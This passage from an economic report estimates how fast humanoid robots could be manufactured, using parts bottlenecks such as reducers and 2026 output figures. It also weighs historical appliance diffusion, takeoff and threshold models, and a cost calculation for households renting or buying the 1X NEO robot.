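Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position at the joints, would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Supplies of planetary roller screws would be enough for 1.5 million, and servo motors for 4.5 million. Public data on these parts is poor, so the true limits are probably higher. Cameras, bearings and wiring would not limit production, and neither would batteries at 10 million robots a year. Batteries might limit it at a billion a year, because robots with 2 kWh each would use all the batteries the world now makes.

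Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, with tolerances measured in micrometres. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accepting thin margins. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and they consider a ten- to thirtyfold increase plausible with one. Hands could offset some of that increase, because a design with as many small finger actuators as Tesla's Optimus could need three times as many reducers as the simple model. But a robot on wheels needs none for hips, knees or ankles.

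After considering both factories and parts, they lower the range that the wartime record suggested. Building capacity would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of growth at full speed. They consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck with reducers, and probably simple designs without dexterous hands.

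### Why the estimates differ

Todd's figure is about a hundred times higher than the top of Epoch AI's plausible range, partly because the two estimates are for different dates. If annual humanoid output started at 200,000 and grew 5.5-fold each year, the fastest rate in Epoch AI's wartime comparison, it would reach a billion after five years. Todd's scenario therefore amounts to sustaining that rate for five years instead of three, with no shortage of parts.

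Todd and Epoch AI disagree mainly about parts. Todd treats a kilogram of car as equivalent to a kilogram of robot, apart from the 50% allowance for conversion, but cars have few precision joints. Building a billion of Epoch AI's simple humanoids a year would require 10 billion planetary and cycloidal reducers, 2,000 times current annual production. Todd did warn that a particular component might be the bottleneck.

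Estimates based on floor space are also lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 vehicles. At that density, all the world's car plants could make about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of what Todd's weights imply. But the robot figure is based on one Agility factory's production target, not its output. Tesla is planning for a ratio closer to Todd's. It wants to make a million robots a year in the part of its Fremont factory that had capacity for about 100,000 Model S and Model X cars.

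Neither calculation includes robots that build robots, which could make growth self-reinforcing. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides this process into stages. Denain and Rivière expect it to matter only after the first few waves of production, since a few hundred thousand robots would add little to the existing industrial workforce. They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in history, but leaves this out of his five-year estimate. AI could perhaps help soonest with design, by finding joints that need fewer or simpler gears, which would raise the limit on production without new gear factories.

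Others expect ordinary delays to take up most of the time. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* estimated that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. The participant compared this with Waymo's driverless taxis, which already work but will take years to spread. This estimate includes regulatory approval as well as manufacture, so it doesn't directly contradict either of the other estimates.

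### Output and new capacity in 2026

So far, 2026 fits Epoch AI's path fairly well. Counterpoint Research's count for the first half of the year averages about 11,000 robots a quarter, and the total for the third quarter was more than 16,000, so output is doubling about every eight months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, whereas doubling every six months would have given 64,000. Growth is slowing, much as Denain and Rivière assumed. Output now has to double about every ten months to reach their 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

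The head of a Chinese industry body gave a much higher count, saying that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). If that is right, production is several months ahead of the path, which matters little over a decade.

Established makers are adding capacity quickly. AgiBot had built a total of 20,000 humanoids by September and shipped about half of them in the first six months of this year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint Research reported that UBTECH, another Chinese maker, doubled its 2026 target for its industrial model to around 5,000. These numbers are large for the industry but very small compared with either forecast.

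Tesla's Fremont line is the best test yet of converting a car factory to make robots. Elon Musk announced early in 2026 that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X there. In July the company was still installing the robot line, and Musk told investors that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale up, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Production had begun by October, about nine months after the announcement, which is within Epoch AI's range for a conversion.

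Musk expects the line to take at least another year to reach its full speed of 20,000 robots a week, Lambert reported, because parts of the design are still changing. Besides the hands, a Tesla engineer named the robot's custom gears as a reliability concern. Tesla published no figure for current output and left the Optimus entry in its capacity table blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The robot has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits output. Unless Tesla can make enough gears of its own, this one line at full speed would need reducers for twice as many humanoids as the world's suppliers can now support, by Epoch AI's count.

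Conversion therefore seems to take closer to two years than nine months when measured to full output. Tesla is also building a line in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year. If both lines reached their targets, together they would make about 1% of Todd's billion robots, but slightly more than the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for world output in 2030.

### When production would limit adoption

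Factory capacity does not currently limit humanoid production. Agility designed its Oregon plant to make up to 10,000 a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500. IDC's April forecast of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030 assumes growth of nearly 95% a year. Building that many would take roughly all of today's reducer supply, but that supply is expected to have quadrupled by then. At that rate of growth, manufacturers would have little trouble filling orders.

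After a sudden leap in capability, manufacturing would limit adoption for several years. Suppose annual output of humanoids grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 10 million at the end of 2030. Factories would build about 7.5 million in those three years for all the world's homes and workplaces, so most people who wanted one would have to wait.

Households would probably get robots last. When robots are scarce, manufacturers can charge well above cost, and the buyers who get the most work out of each robot can pay the most. A warehouse might run one for 20 hours a day, whereas a household with three hours of chores would leave it idle most of the time. A shortage of gearboxes could therefore delay household adoption by years while hardly slowing adoption in logistics or hotels.

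Both production estimates assume a buyer for every robot, so they are of little use for predicting adoption once supply catches up. In the Second World War, governments bought nearly everything the converted factories could make, and Denain and Rivière note that output collapsed as soon as the governments stopped buying. Robot makers have no such guaranteed buyer and will build the twentieth giant factory only if the robots from the first few sell. Slow uptake by households and firms would therefore also keep production far below what is physically possible.

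## How fast household machines have spread

Televisions spread from 10% to 50% of American homes in about four years, while dishwashers took about thirty. Factories could mass-produce both, so the difference came mostly from the homes and the people living in them.

### Seven machines compared

The table gives approximate US dates, several of them interpolated. Econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014) lists ownership in 1920. Scott (2020) collected trade figures for the next two decades in *"Forced selling", domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*. Gizmodo's *We're Still Waiting On The Dishwasher Utopia* covers the dishwasher. The smartphone row counts adults, as do the smartphone figures in Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)*, the dataset behind many popular charts. Most of that dataset's appliance figures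 count households.

| Machine | First sale for US homes | 10% own one | 50% own one | Years from first sale to 50% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric washing machine | about 1908 | about 1922 | about 1941 | 33 | 19 |
| Portable vacuum cleaner | 1908 | about 1921 | about 1950 | 42 | 29 |
| Electric refrigerator | about 1913 | about 1931 | about 1941 | 28 | 10 |
| Electric dishwasher | early 1920s | about 1966 | about 1997 | about 75 | 31 |
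| Television | about 1939 | 1950 | about 1954 | 15 | 4 |
| Microwave oven | 1955 | about 1979 | about 1986 | 31 | 7 |
| Smartphone (adults) | 1994 | about 2008 | about 2012 | 18 | 4 |

The older dates could be wrong by several years, partly because the trade press counted appliances as a share of homes with electricity. Scott's figure for washing machines in 1925 is 24% of wired homes, or about 13% of all homes, since only a little over half had power. The World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century's most disruptive technologies* (2015) reports that about a third of households had a washer or a vacuum cleaner in the 1920s, which is probably also a share of wired homes. The trade press estimated that 5.7 million homes had electric washers in January 1929, or about 19% of some 30 million households. MacSurfer's *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph* gives a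 figure that is too low, at under 10% in 1930.

Later figures conflict too. *Labor-saving durables, women's labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy* (Scott and Pavlisa, 2025) reproduces trade data showing refrigerators in 98% of American homes in 1959 and washers in 93%. Gizmodo gives 83% and 71% for 1971. Refrigerator ownership did not fall in the 1960s, so at least one set is wrong or counts something different. The large gaps between machines are more reliable than any single date.

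### Why some machines spread slowly

Lack of electricity slowed the spread of early electric appliances. The share of American homes with power rose from 8% in 1907 to 35% in 1920 and more than half in 1925. Manufacturers advertised electric cookers widely before the First World War, but *Advertising to the American Woman 1900–1999* (2016) reports that scarce and expensive power held back sales until the 1930s. Robots would face little of this delay in rich countries, because nearly every home already has electricity and most have an internet connection.

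Space was a more persistent problem. A 1930s washing machine needed rinse tubs beside it, which could triple the floor area it took up. Among New England families earning $3,000 to $3,500 a year, 64% in small cities owned a powered washer, but only 8% in the largest cities did. Scott thinks the difference probably came from the small apartments and houses in large cities.

Renting had a similar effect. In Britain in 1953, about 23% of homeowners had a washing machine, compared with about 8% of private tenants. Homeowners were richer, but Scott and Pavlisa found that tenure still mattered after they accounted for income, partly because owner-occupied houses tended to be newer and have bigger kitchens. Dishwashers usually need a water supply, a drain and a gap in the kitchen cabinets, so a tenant who wants one often has to persuade a landlord to install it. A robot that needs only a charging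 point avoids this problem, and a tenant can take it to their next home. But it still needs room to move around, which small homes may not have.

International data suggest that something besides wariness of machines slowed the spread of some appliances. In 1959, 70.5% of homes in England and Wales had a vacuum cleaner, close to the American figure of 73%, but only 14.6% had a refrigerator. The vacuum cleaner was the cheapest of the appliances compared and needed no permanent place in the kitchen. British governments also taxed most household appliances at 50% or more of the wholesale price for much of the 1950s, and credit rules often required buyers to pay half the price up front. American investigators at the time thought taxes and credit rules were the main cause of low sales.

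The washing machine is the most useful of the slow cases because neither price nor wiring explains its slow spread. In 1940 the average washer cost less than half as much as the average refrigerator and was cheaper to run. Yet refrigerators overtook washers that year, even though only 1% of wired homes had a refrigerator in 1925. Washer ownership rose at a fairly steady rate between the wars, without the sharp upward turn of an S-curve.

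Scott's main explanation is that the early electric washer made laundry less strenuous but saved little time. Someone had to stay with the machine and feed each wet item through powered rollers between stages of the wash. Commercial laundries took over the whole job, and about nine million families used them in 1928, compared with fewer than six million that had an electric washer. The laundries were also well organized, and in 1925 they began a $4 million advertising campaign against home washing. Refrigerator makers faced easier competition from the ice trade, and their product did the same job as an icebox without requiring a new routine.

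Cheap domestic labour slowed adoption further. In 1947, 36% of urban families in the American South had a washing machine, against 61% nationally. White families there could hire Black laundresses at very low wages, and Scott also cites the attitude, inherited from slavery, that heavy housework was beneath white women. Similarly, a family that already pays a cleaner may have less reason to buy a home robot than a slightly poorer family that does its own cleaning.

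Manufacturers relied on door-to-door salesmen to sell machines that changed people's habits. The washer maker Easy made 70–75% of its sales this way in the 1920s. Its rival Maytag expected six demonstrations to lead to three home trials and one sale. About three-quarters of Maytag's customers paid in instalments.

Washing machines took off in the 1950s with affordable automatic models, which people could leave running. Bendix, an aviation company, had introduced the first automatic in the late 1930s, after its inventors looked for backing outside the washing machine industry. The closest equivalent for robots is the step from doing chores while the owner stays nearby to working in an empty home. If the comparison holds, robots that need watching could sell steadily for years without taking off.

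### Entertainment and housework

Televisions and smartphones spread faster than the other machines in the table, and both are used mainly for entertainment and communication. Bowden and Offer's *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994), which compared the United States and Britain from the 1920s, found that electrical goods used for entertainment spread faster than those used for housework and took priority in household spending.

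They distinguished between time-saving goods, such as washing machines, and time-using goods, such as televisions, which make free time more enjoyable. An hour of entertainment gives people more pleasure than an hour of saved work, at least at first, and they watch more until another hour is no more satisfying than an hour of housework. The whole family also enjoyed a television, while a washing machine mainly helped the housewife. Scott and Pavlisa add that a husband who controlled the money might put his own entertainment before his wife's free time.

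In their survey data for 1953, British families in which the wife had a job were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to own a washing machine or refrigerator, after allowing for family income and other differences. An extra pound earned by a wife also raised the chance of ownership about twice as much as an extra pound earned by a husband. But they found no significant effect from the wife's earnings as a fraction of the husband's, a more direct measure of bargaining power. That test was weak because many couples had not reported both incomes.

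Later studies of takeoff support this pattern. Tellis, Stremersch and Yin found in 2003 that entertainment products in Europe took off four times as fast as kitchen and laundry appliances. *Global Takeoff of New Products*, which covers 16 products in 31 countries, also found a substantial difference between products for work and products for fun.

The pattern has exceptions. The microwave saved time, yet it went from 10% to 50% of homes in seven years, and the refrigerator took only ten. Both machines plug in, need no plumbing, and work without attention. Part of the apparent preference for fun may therefore be a preference for machines that are easy to install and use. People might also buy a home robot for company or to show to guests, which would make it partly a time-using product, but those sales could end when the novelty wore off.

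Household machines have often saved less time than their buyers might have expected. In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues that appliances reduced effort but also raised standards. As washing became easier, people changed their sheets and underwear more often. Housewives also took back jobs that servants, laundries and delivery drivers had done. Americans spent an average of 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, even though the machines had improved greatly.

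Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that weekly housework in the average household fell from 58 hours in 1900 to 18 in 1975, and argue that appliances helped married women take paid jobs. A government study of 12 farm wives in 1945–46 gave detailed results for only one of them. Her laundry load took about four hours without electrical equipment and 41 minutes with it. She already had a petrol-powered washer, so the comparison understates the time saved by switching from a scrubboard.

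The two accounts differ partly because they include different work. Greenwood and colleagues' figure of 18 hours covers cooking, laundry and cleaning, whereas Cowan's total of 50 to 60 hours for a full-time housewife also includes childcare, shopping and driving. Most of the evidence in the dispute also came from changes in averages over time, without data on which homes owned which machines. *Appliances and their impact* used an Australian survey that recorded both housework and appliance ownership, and found that owning appliances rarely reduced women's housework and was sometimes associated with more of it. Households with more housework may be more likely to buy appliances, so this does not prove that the machines created work.

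Washing machines reached nearly every home that had room for one, even though weekly laundry time hardly fell, so Cowan's argument does not imply that people will refuse to buy robots. Higher standards might even increase demand, because a robot that worked alone could clean the floors every day without taking any more of its owner's time. If the owner had to supervise the extra cleaning, higher standards would reduce the hours saved.

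### When sales take off

Before a machine reaches 10% of homes, its sales usually take off. *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), by Golder and Tellis, was the first systematic study of takeoff in new household products. It found that sales rose sharply at takeoff, by more than 400% on average, rather than following the smooth curve produced by standard diffusion models such as the Bass model. A product with low sales can double them without having taken off, so Golder and Tellis required a larger percentage increase when starting sales were lower. Their rule identified the takeoff correctly in over 90% of product categories.

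For 16 products introduced after the Second World War, they found these averages:

| At takeoff | Average |
|---|---|
| Years since introduction | 6 |
| Price compared with the introductory price | 63% |
| Share of households that owned the product | 1.7% |

Products introduced before the war took 18 years. Many takeoffs also happened near prices of $1,000, $500 or $100, without adjustment for inflation.

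Golder and Tellis then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. In its common form, the model is

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1P(t)+\beta_2Y+\beta_3S(t)}$$

where h(t) is the chance of takeoff in year t, h₀(t) is a baseline that depends on the product's age, P is its price, Y is the year of introduction and S is the share of households that already own it. Lower prices and higher ownership both went with a greater chance of takeoff. Predictions made at a product's introduction were wrong by 1.9 years on average.

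Golder and Tellis warn that higher sales can also lower prices, by making production cheaper. A company that cut its price by 37% would therefore not necessarily cause a takeoff. The averages also come from products that eventually took off, and a forecaster can't know in a robot's first years whether it will take off.

1X's NEO costs $20,000, and 63% of that would be $12,600. An ownership share of 1.7% would mean about 2.3 million American homes, which is nearly as many as all the humanoids of any kind that Bank of America's forecast implies worldwide from 2026 to 2030. If household robots took off at the average ownership share, the bank's forecast would rule out an American takeoff before the 2030s. Takeoff could come earlier in a smaller group, such as wealthy homeowners, but it would hardly show in national figures.

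### Are adoption lags getting shorter?

Many people claim that each new technology spreads faster than the last. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) reports that cars took 74 years to go from around 10% to 90% of US households, telephones 66, cookers 54 and colour televisions 19. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States* compares the telephone, which took about 80 years to approach saturation, with the smartphone, which took about a decade to reach a majority. These two figures measure different levels of adoption, and the smartphone figure counts people instead of households.

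Lists of 10%-to-90% adoption lags are biased towards fast products. A product has no such lag until it reaches 90%, so among recent inventions only the fast ones qualify. The dishwasher is missing from the list because it is in only about 75% of American homes after a century. The early products also needed roads, telephone lines or gas pipes, and spread during a depression and two world wars.

The seven machines in this section's first table do not show a steady trend either. Smartphones took about as long to go from 10% to 50% as televisions had more than fifty years earlier. Dishwashers came after refrigerators but took three times as long. Among housework machines, the microwave spread much faster than the early washer and vacuum cleaner, but a single case is not enough to establish a trend.

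Van den Bulte tested this more carefully in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), using data on 31 electrical household products in the United States from 1923 to 1996. He measured the time each product took to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated maximum adoption, so products that never reached every home could be included. The average was 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980, an increase in speed of about 2% a year.

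Adoption did accelerate, but Van den Bulte explained almost all of the acceleration by rising purchasing power, changes in unemployment and population, and a different mix of products. Expensive products spread more slowly. His results therefore do not support a general law that every new machine will spread faster than older ones. If the 2% trend continued, a product that reached 5% of homes in 2030 would climb in only two and a half years, which seems implausible for anything as expensive as a humanoid.

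Rising incomes may not speed the spread of household machines as much as that of other products. In a later comparison of rich and poor countries, Sood and Van den Bulte (2020) found that income growth was associated with faster growth in ownership of electronics and telecommunications products, but not of home appliances. They also warned that forecasts for better-off households can badly overstate adoption by the typical household in a poor country. Worldwide robot forecasts would likewise overstate adoption if they applied the habits of wealthy city residents to everyone.

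Comin and Hobijn's often-cited average lag of 45 years runs from a technology's invention anywhere in the world to when a given country starts using it, which could be decades before half that country's households own it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that it was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn seldom had a record of when adoption began, so they inferred the date from the shape of the country's later usage curve. By this measure, the lag for humanoids has already ended in countries where customers are using them.

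Early arrival also doesn't guarantee heavy use. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that countries now receive new technologies at more similar dates but may be diverging in how much they use them, according to a review in Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues' *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (2025). The same review describes how the spread of solar power slowed in Britain and Germany after taking off, when governments changed their policies and the public began to argue about costs.

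| Study | Lag measured | Older products | Newer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Brew | 10% to 90% of US households | 66 years for the telephone | 19 years for colour television |
| Golder and Tellis | US introduction to takeoff | 18 years before the Second World War | 6 years after it |
| Van den Bulte | 10% to 90% of a product's own ceiling, US | 13.8 years, for 5% ownership in 1946 | 6.9 years, for 5% ownership in 1980 |
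| Comin and Hobijn | Invention to a country's first adoption | Above the 45-year average | Below it |

Adoption lags have probably shortened on average, especially between introduction and takeoff. The evidence that they have shortened for expensive housework machines is much weaker, and the type of product seems to matter more than the decade.

### Generative AI is a poor comparison

Generative AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In US surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, about 55% of adults under 65 used it by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. About 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM introduced its first model in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic.

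The comparison with computers is already uneven, because a personal computer was a large purchase in the early 1980s, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free in a minute. The phones, computers and networks that made this possible had taken decades to spread. The surveys also count people who have used a program, which is a much lower standard than owning a machine. Counting robots the same way would mean including everyone who had been served by one in a restaurant.

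People would have to buy a household robot, so the smartphone is a better comparison than smartphone software. But the smartphone had an advantage over a first household robot, which would not replace an existing product. Most smartphone buyers already owned a mobile phone and paid for a monthly contract, so they were replacing a familiar product, often with a subsidy from the network.

Generative AI is more relevant to what happens after people have bought robots. If a company taught its robots to cook, it could send the new skill to every suitable machine overnight. A household that had bought a robot to fold laundry would then have one that could also cook, without making another decision. The share of households with a robot would grow as it does for appliances, but the work each robot does could grow at closer to the speed of software.

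Updates could also encourage people to buy earlier, because the robot would improve after purchase. But buyers who expect better hands or a lower price next year have a reason to wait. Past appliances are little guide to which effect would be larger, because owners could not upgrade a 1925 washing machine to an automatic one.

### Robot vacuums and lawn mowers

Robot vacuum cleaners are the closest precedent for robots in homes. Electrolux sold an early model in 2001, and iRobot introduced the much cheaper Roomba in September 2002 for about $200, or around $360 in 2026 money. Many families could afford a Roomba, it needed no installation, and it could vacuum while its owner was out. iRobot sold more than a million in roughly the first two years.

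Robot vacuums took well over a decade to reach 10% of US households. Most company estimates and consumer surveys now put the share between 10% and 20%. Televisions reached half of homes 15 years after they first went on sale. The early rise in robot vacuum sales was a poor guide to how soon a majority of households would own one.

Worldwide ownership is lower still. If all of Denain and Rivière's 33 million wheeled robots for 2025 were vacuum cleaners, output had been doubling every three and a half years, and each robot lasted five years, the number in use would be

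$$33\text{ million}\times\left(1+0.82+0.67+0.55+0.45\right)\approx 115\text{ million}$$

That is about 5% of the world's roughly 2.3 billion households, or about 6% if the robots last seven years. Both figures are slightly too high because some wheeled robots work in businesses and some homes have more than one robot vacuum.

The first robot vacuums, like early washing machines, needed a lot of attention. They bumped around a room more or less at random, got stuck on cables and rugs, and had a small bin that somebody had to empty. From the 2010s, manufacturers added laser sensors or cameras so the robot could map a home and clean it in straight lines. Later models empty their own bins into a dock, and some wash and dry their own mops. Chinese companies brought mapping to much cheaper models, and prices now range from under $200 to well over $1,000. Sales grew as the robots needed less attention,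 but lower prices, advertising and the pandemic also helped, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

Many people who own a robot vacuum still need an ordinary one for stairs, sofas and corners. The robot also saves only part of a chore that takes most households an hour or two a week. A capable general-purpose robot could save many more hours, which is a good reason to expect it to spread faster. But it will cost far more than $200 at first and be heavier and more dangerous, so it could also spread more slowly than the robot vacuum did.

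Robot lawn mowers took even longer to become popular. The Swedish company Husqvarna has sold them since 1995. For most of that time, buyers had to lay a wire around the edge of the lawn to keep the mower inside, which took hours of work or a paid installer. Newer models navigate by satellite signals, cameras or laser sensors instead, and some cost under $1,000. Denain and Rivière report that mower production is now growing by more than 300% a year, which suggests that removing the installation can matter as much as improving the mowing. Most households worldwide have no lawn, so the share that own a robot mower would remain small even after a long boom.

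iRobot made robot vacuums famous but did not benefit from their later growth. Its revenue fell from about $1.56 billion in 2021 to $682 million in 2024, as Chinese makers such as Roborock and Ecovacs sold robots with better features at lower prices. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in 2022 but dropped the deal in January 2024, when EU regulators were preparing to block it. US tariffs then raised the cost of the robots iRobot imported from Vietnam. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, planning to transfer ownership to Picea, its Chinese manufacturer and main lender.

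World production of wheeled robots kept growing as iRobot declined. The competition that bankrupted iRobot also gave buyers cheaper and better machines, so the failure of a leading humanoid company would not by itself show that households had rejected robots. Such a failure could still delay adoption if investors stopped funding similar companies, or if buyers worried that they would no longer get updates and spare parts for an expensive robot.

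## When a robot is worth its price to a household

Expensive household machines have mostly spread more slowly than cheap ones. One explanation is that a machine is worth its price to some families years before it is to others. The economic historian Paul David developed this idea in the 1960s while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain.

### The reaper and the threshold model

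Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016). McCormick sold two reapers in 1840 and 29 in 1843, while he and his brothers sold more than 5,000 in 1859. David argued that most farms had been too small for a reaper, whereas earlier historians had attributed the surge in sales to high wheat prices during the Crimean War. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, so it paid only on farms with enough grain. Railway building then raised wages in the Midwest, which lowered the acreage at which a reaper was cheaper than hired hands.

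Economists before David mostly attributed slow diffusion to ignorance. In their "contagion" models, the new machine is better for everybody, and people adopt it after hearing about it from someone who has one. In David's model, all the farmers know about the reaper and calculate correctly, yet most still don't buy it for years.

David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, gives the general version. Each possible buyer has some characteristic z, such as acres of grain, and the machine pays for everyone whose z is above a threshold z*. If F(z*) is the share of buyers below the threshold, the share who adopt is

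$$D = 1-F(z^*)$$

A robot is worth buying when the labour it saves a household each year is worth more than the robot's yearly cost. As that cost falls, robots become worthwhile first for the few households with high incomes or a great deal of housework, then for the large group in the middle, and finally for those with little money or little to clean. Adoption therefore follows an S-curve, even if nobody copies their neighbours.

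If a robot's value to households follows a log-logistic distribution, a common choice, and its cost falls at a steady rate λ, the share of homes that own one follows exactly the logistic curve used to describe ownership shares, with steepness r = γλ. The number γ is higher when households are more alike, and is about 2 for a distribution as unequal as American household incomes. If the value of a robot varied that much and its yearly cost fell by 10% a year, ownership would take about 21 years to climb from 10% to 90% of homes. If the cost fell by 20% a year, it would take about 10 years.

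Contagion and threshold models can produce the same adoption curve, so sales figures alone can't show which is right. Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman (2022) explain in *Adoption of Innovations* that contagion models are convenient when only total sales are known, while threshold models can use data on individual buyers. If robot prices stop falling, the threshold model predicts that adoption will stop too unless wages rise or the robots improve, while the contagion model predicts that it will continue until everyone has heard about them.

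David's account of the reaper has serious critics. *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (Olmstead 1979) reported that correcting two of David's inputs raised the threshold acreage by about 93%. Olmstead had also objected that farmers shared reapers, and that the machines of the 1830s were crude prototypes compared with those of the 1860s. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode 1995) later found that a surprising number of early buyers had small farms, and that local markets for reaping services sped up diffusion. The threshold therefore depends on all the work a machine does, including work for other people. If four flats shared a robot, each would need only a quarter as much housework to justify it.

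### The calculation for NEO

A household gains from a robot when

$$52\,v\,(h-s)\ge C$$

Here h is the hours of housework the robot takes over each week, s is the hours the household spends each week looking after it, v is the value of an hour, and C is the yearly cost. A household's adoption threshold is the highest price at which the condition holds.

1X rents NEO for $499 a month, or $5,988 a year. If the robot needed no attention, it would have to replace 5.8 hours of housework a week valued at $20 an hour to be worth the rent, or 3.3 hours at $35, a typical rate for a cleaner.

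Buying NEO for $20,000 looks cheaper, at $4,000 a year over five years if the robot is then worth nothing. But the buyer also gives up interest on the money, and, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, the price includes only a three-year warranty. The table adds assumed costs of 6% interest and $2,000 a year for repairs in the fourth and fifth years. Electricity costs too little to matter.

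In the lines that include attention and breakages, the owner is assumed to spend ten minutes a day preparing rooms and giving instructions, plus ten minutes on each failed chore. The robot does three chores a day, each with 20 steps, and succeeds at each step 99% of the time. Two accidents a year cost $150 each. The total is 1.8 hours of the owner's time a week and $300 in breakages a year.

| Costs included | Hours to replace each week, at $20 | At $35 |
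|---|---|---|
| Rent only | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Rent, attention and breakages | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Purchase price only, over five years | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Purchase, interest and repairs | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Purchase, interest, repairs, attention and breakages | 7.4 | 5.0 |

Reliability has a large effect on whether a robot is worth its price. If the robot succeeded at 95% of steps, the owner would have to fix about 13 failed chores a week, and accidents would rise in proportion, to about seven a year. A rented robot would then need to replace about ten hours of work a week, valued at $20 an hour, to break even.

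Speed matters less, up to a point. A robot working at a fifth of a person's pace, roughly that of the best laundry robots on towels, would need 29 hours a week to replace 5.8 hours of human work. NEO runs for about four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so the work would use about one full charge a day.

1X could not afford to have its operators do all this work. If they steered the robot at half a person's speed, replacing 5.8 hours of a person's weekly work would take them over 11 hours. 1X could pay them $10 an hour only by spending the whole rent on wages, which would leave nothing to cover the cost of the robot.

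### How much housework there is to replace

In the US government's American Time Use Survey, adults report spending an average of roughly four hours a week on cleaning and laundry combined. They spend another four to five hours on food, including perhaps one hour clearing up. NEO can't cook or work outdoors, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, so a home with two adults has about ten hours a week of suitable work. Homes with children usually have more.

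If the household values its time at $20 an hour, NEO would have to take over about three-quarters of those ten hours, which is far beyond what it can do alone today. 1X promises that from the first day it will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off lights (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). More than a quarter of American households consist of one person, who has about five hours of suitable work. Even a robot that did all of it would barely be worth its price to someone who values their time at $35 an hour.

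Spending on cleaners gives a rough check on the value of an hour of housework. Perhaps one American household in ten pays for regular cleaning. A cleaner who comes for three hours every two weeks at $35 an hour costs about $2,700 a year, less than half of NEO's rent. Most families with a cleaner therefore buy too few hours for a robot to save them money.

The other nine in ten could also buy an hour of cleaning for $35 but don't. Some dislike having a stranger in the house or don't want the trouble of arranging it, and they might prefer a machine. But many evidently value the hour at less than $35, and for a family short of money even $20 may be too high. Saving time also doesn't give a household the cash to cover NEO's rent, which would take about 7% of the median American household's pre-tax income.

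Old or disabled people could be an exception. If someone can't do the chores, the alternative is paid help for many hours a week, so a robot that replaced even part of that help would be worth far more than one that saved a healthy couple some tidying. But these buyers are also the least able to free a robot that gets stuck.

### Current prices and the cost of building a robot

Several companies have set prices close to NEO's. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits for Voxel, a two-legged home robot that it expects to sell for $20,000 in 2028 or later, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign. The H2, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, lists at $29,900. Commercial robots cost much more. Agility's $300 million order for 1,000 robots, reported by Nexithon Technologies, works out to $300,000 each, though the price may include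 services.

Bank of America's analysts estimated in 2025 that the materials for a humanoid robot cost about $35,000 and would cost about $17,000 by 2030. 1X already sells NEO for less than $35,000. Either NEO is unusually cheap to build, which is possible because it weighs only 30 kg, or 1X is selling it at a loss to get started. A robot's price also has to cover assembly, shipping, warranty repairs and profit, so the bank's projection gives little reason to expect a good home robot for much under $20,000 by 2030.

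Interest, repairs and a five-year life together cost about 28% of the purchase price each year. This gives the highest price that different households should pay:

| Hours saved a week, after attention | Hour worth $10 | Hour worth $20 | Hour worth $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3,700 | $7,500 | $13,100 |
| 5 | $9,400 | $18,700 | $32,800 |
| 8 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $52,500 |

A robot that saves a household eight hours instead of two is worth four times as much to it, so better robots could bring in as many buyers as cheaper ones. Todd expects a robot to cost roughly $10,000 after production increases a thousandfold. If robots sold for that much, a household that saved five hours a week would need to value each hour at only about $11 to justify buying one.

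### Were farmers too slow to buy tractors?

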